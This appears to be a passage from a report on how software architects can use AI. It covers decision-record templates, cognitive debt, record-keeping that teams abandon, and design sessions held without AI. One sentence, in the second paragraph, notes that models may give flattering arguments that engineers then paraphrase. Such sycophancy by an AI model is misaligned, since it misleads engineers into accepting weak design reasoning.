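*Where Architects Sit in the Era of AI*, an InfoQ article by participants in an architects' certification programme, recommends that models describe a system while people write the reasons behind it. It also advises teams to document rejected options and to state in each decision record where people used their judgement. For the ordering system, a model could draw the current structure, and an engineer would explain in their own words why the team had kept a single program and what would make the team reconsider.

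Templates for such records are much older than language models. According to *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?*, Tyree and Akerman proposed one with explicit sections for the rationale, assumptions and consequences. Filling in the assumptions by hand might expose a decision that nobody can explain, which would help reduce cognitive debt. But it does nothing about sycophancy, since an engineer can paraphrase a model's flattering argument.

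The practice also takes effort that many teams do not keep up. *Context Matters* (Vaidhyanathan, 2026) cites a large study of open-source projects, many of which started a collection of decision records and soon abandoned it. Having a model write the records would save work, but models produce generic decisions when they have too little context. Writing a few sentences by hand about the most important decisions may be more realistic than requiring a record of every decision. Neither InfoQ's article nor the research on templates tests whether human-written reasons lead to better designs.

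### Design sessions without AI

The InfoQ article also recommends regular design sessions without AI, in which people work through trade-offs by hand, so that architects stay able to sketch and explain a solution unaided. This advice comes from practitioners and has not been tested. The changes to the Victoria course did not test it, because students could still use AI throughout.

A design session without AI gives engineers practice but may not produce disagreement, since the whole team may favour the same fashionable design. The team may also miss an option that none of them knew but a model might have suggested. A team could get some practice and some disagreement by designing a change unaided, listing the ways it might fail, and then asking a model for a separate list. The engineers could then practise spotting the kinds of failure that only the model listed. Any failures that only the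 team listed would help identify information about the system that the model lacked.
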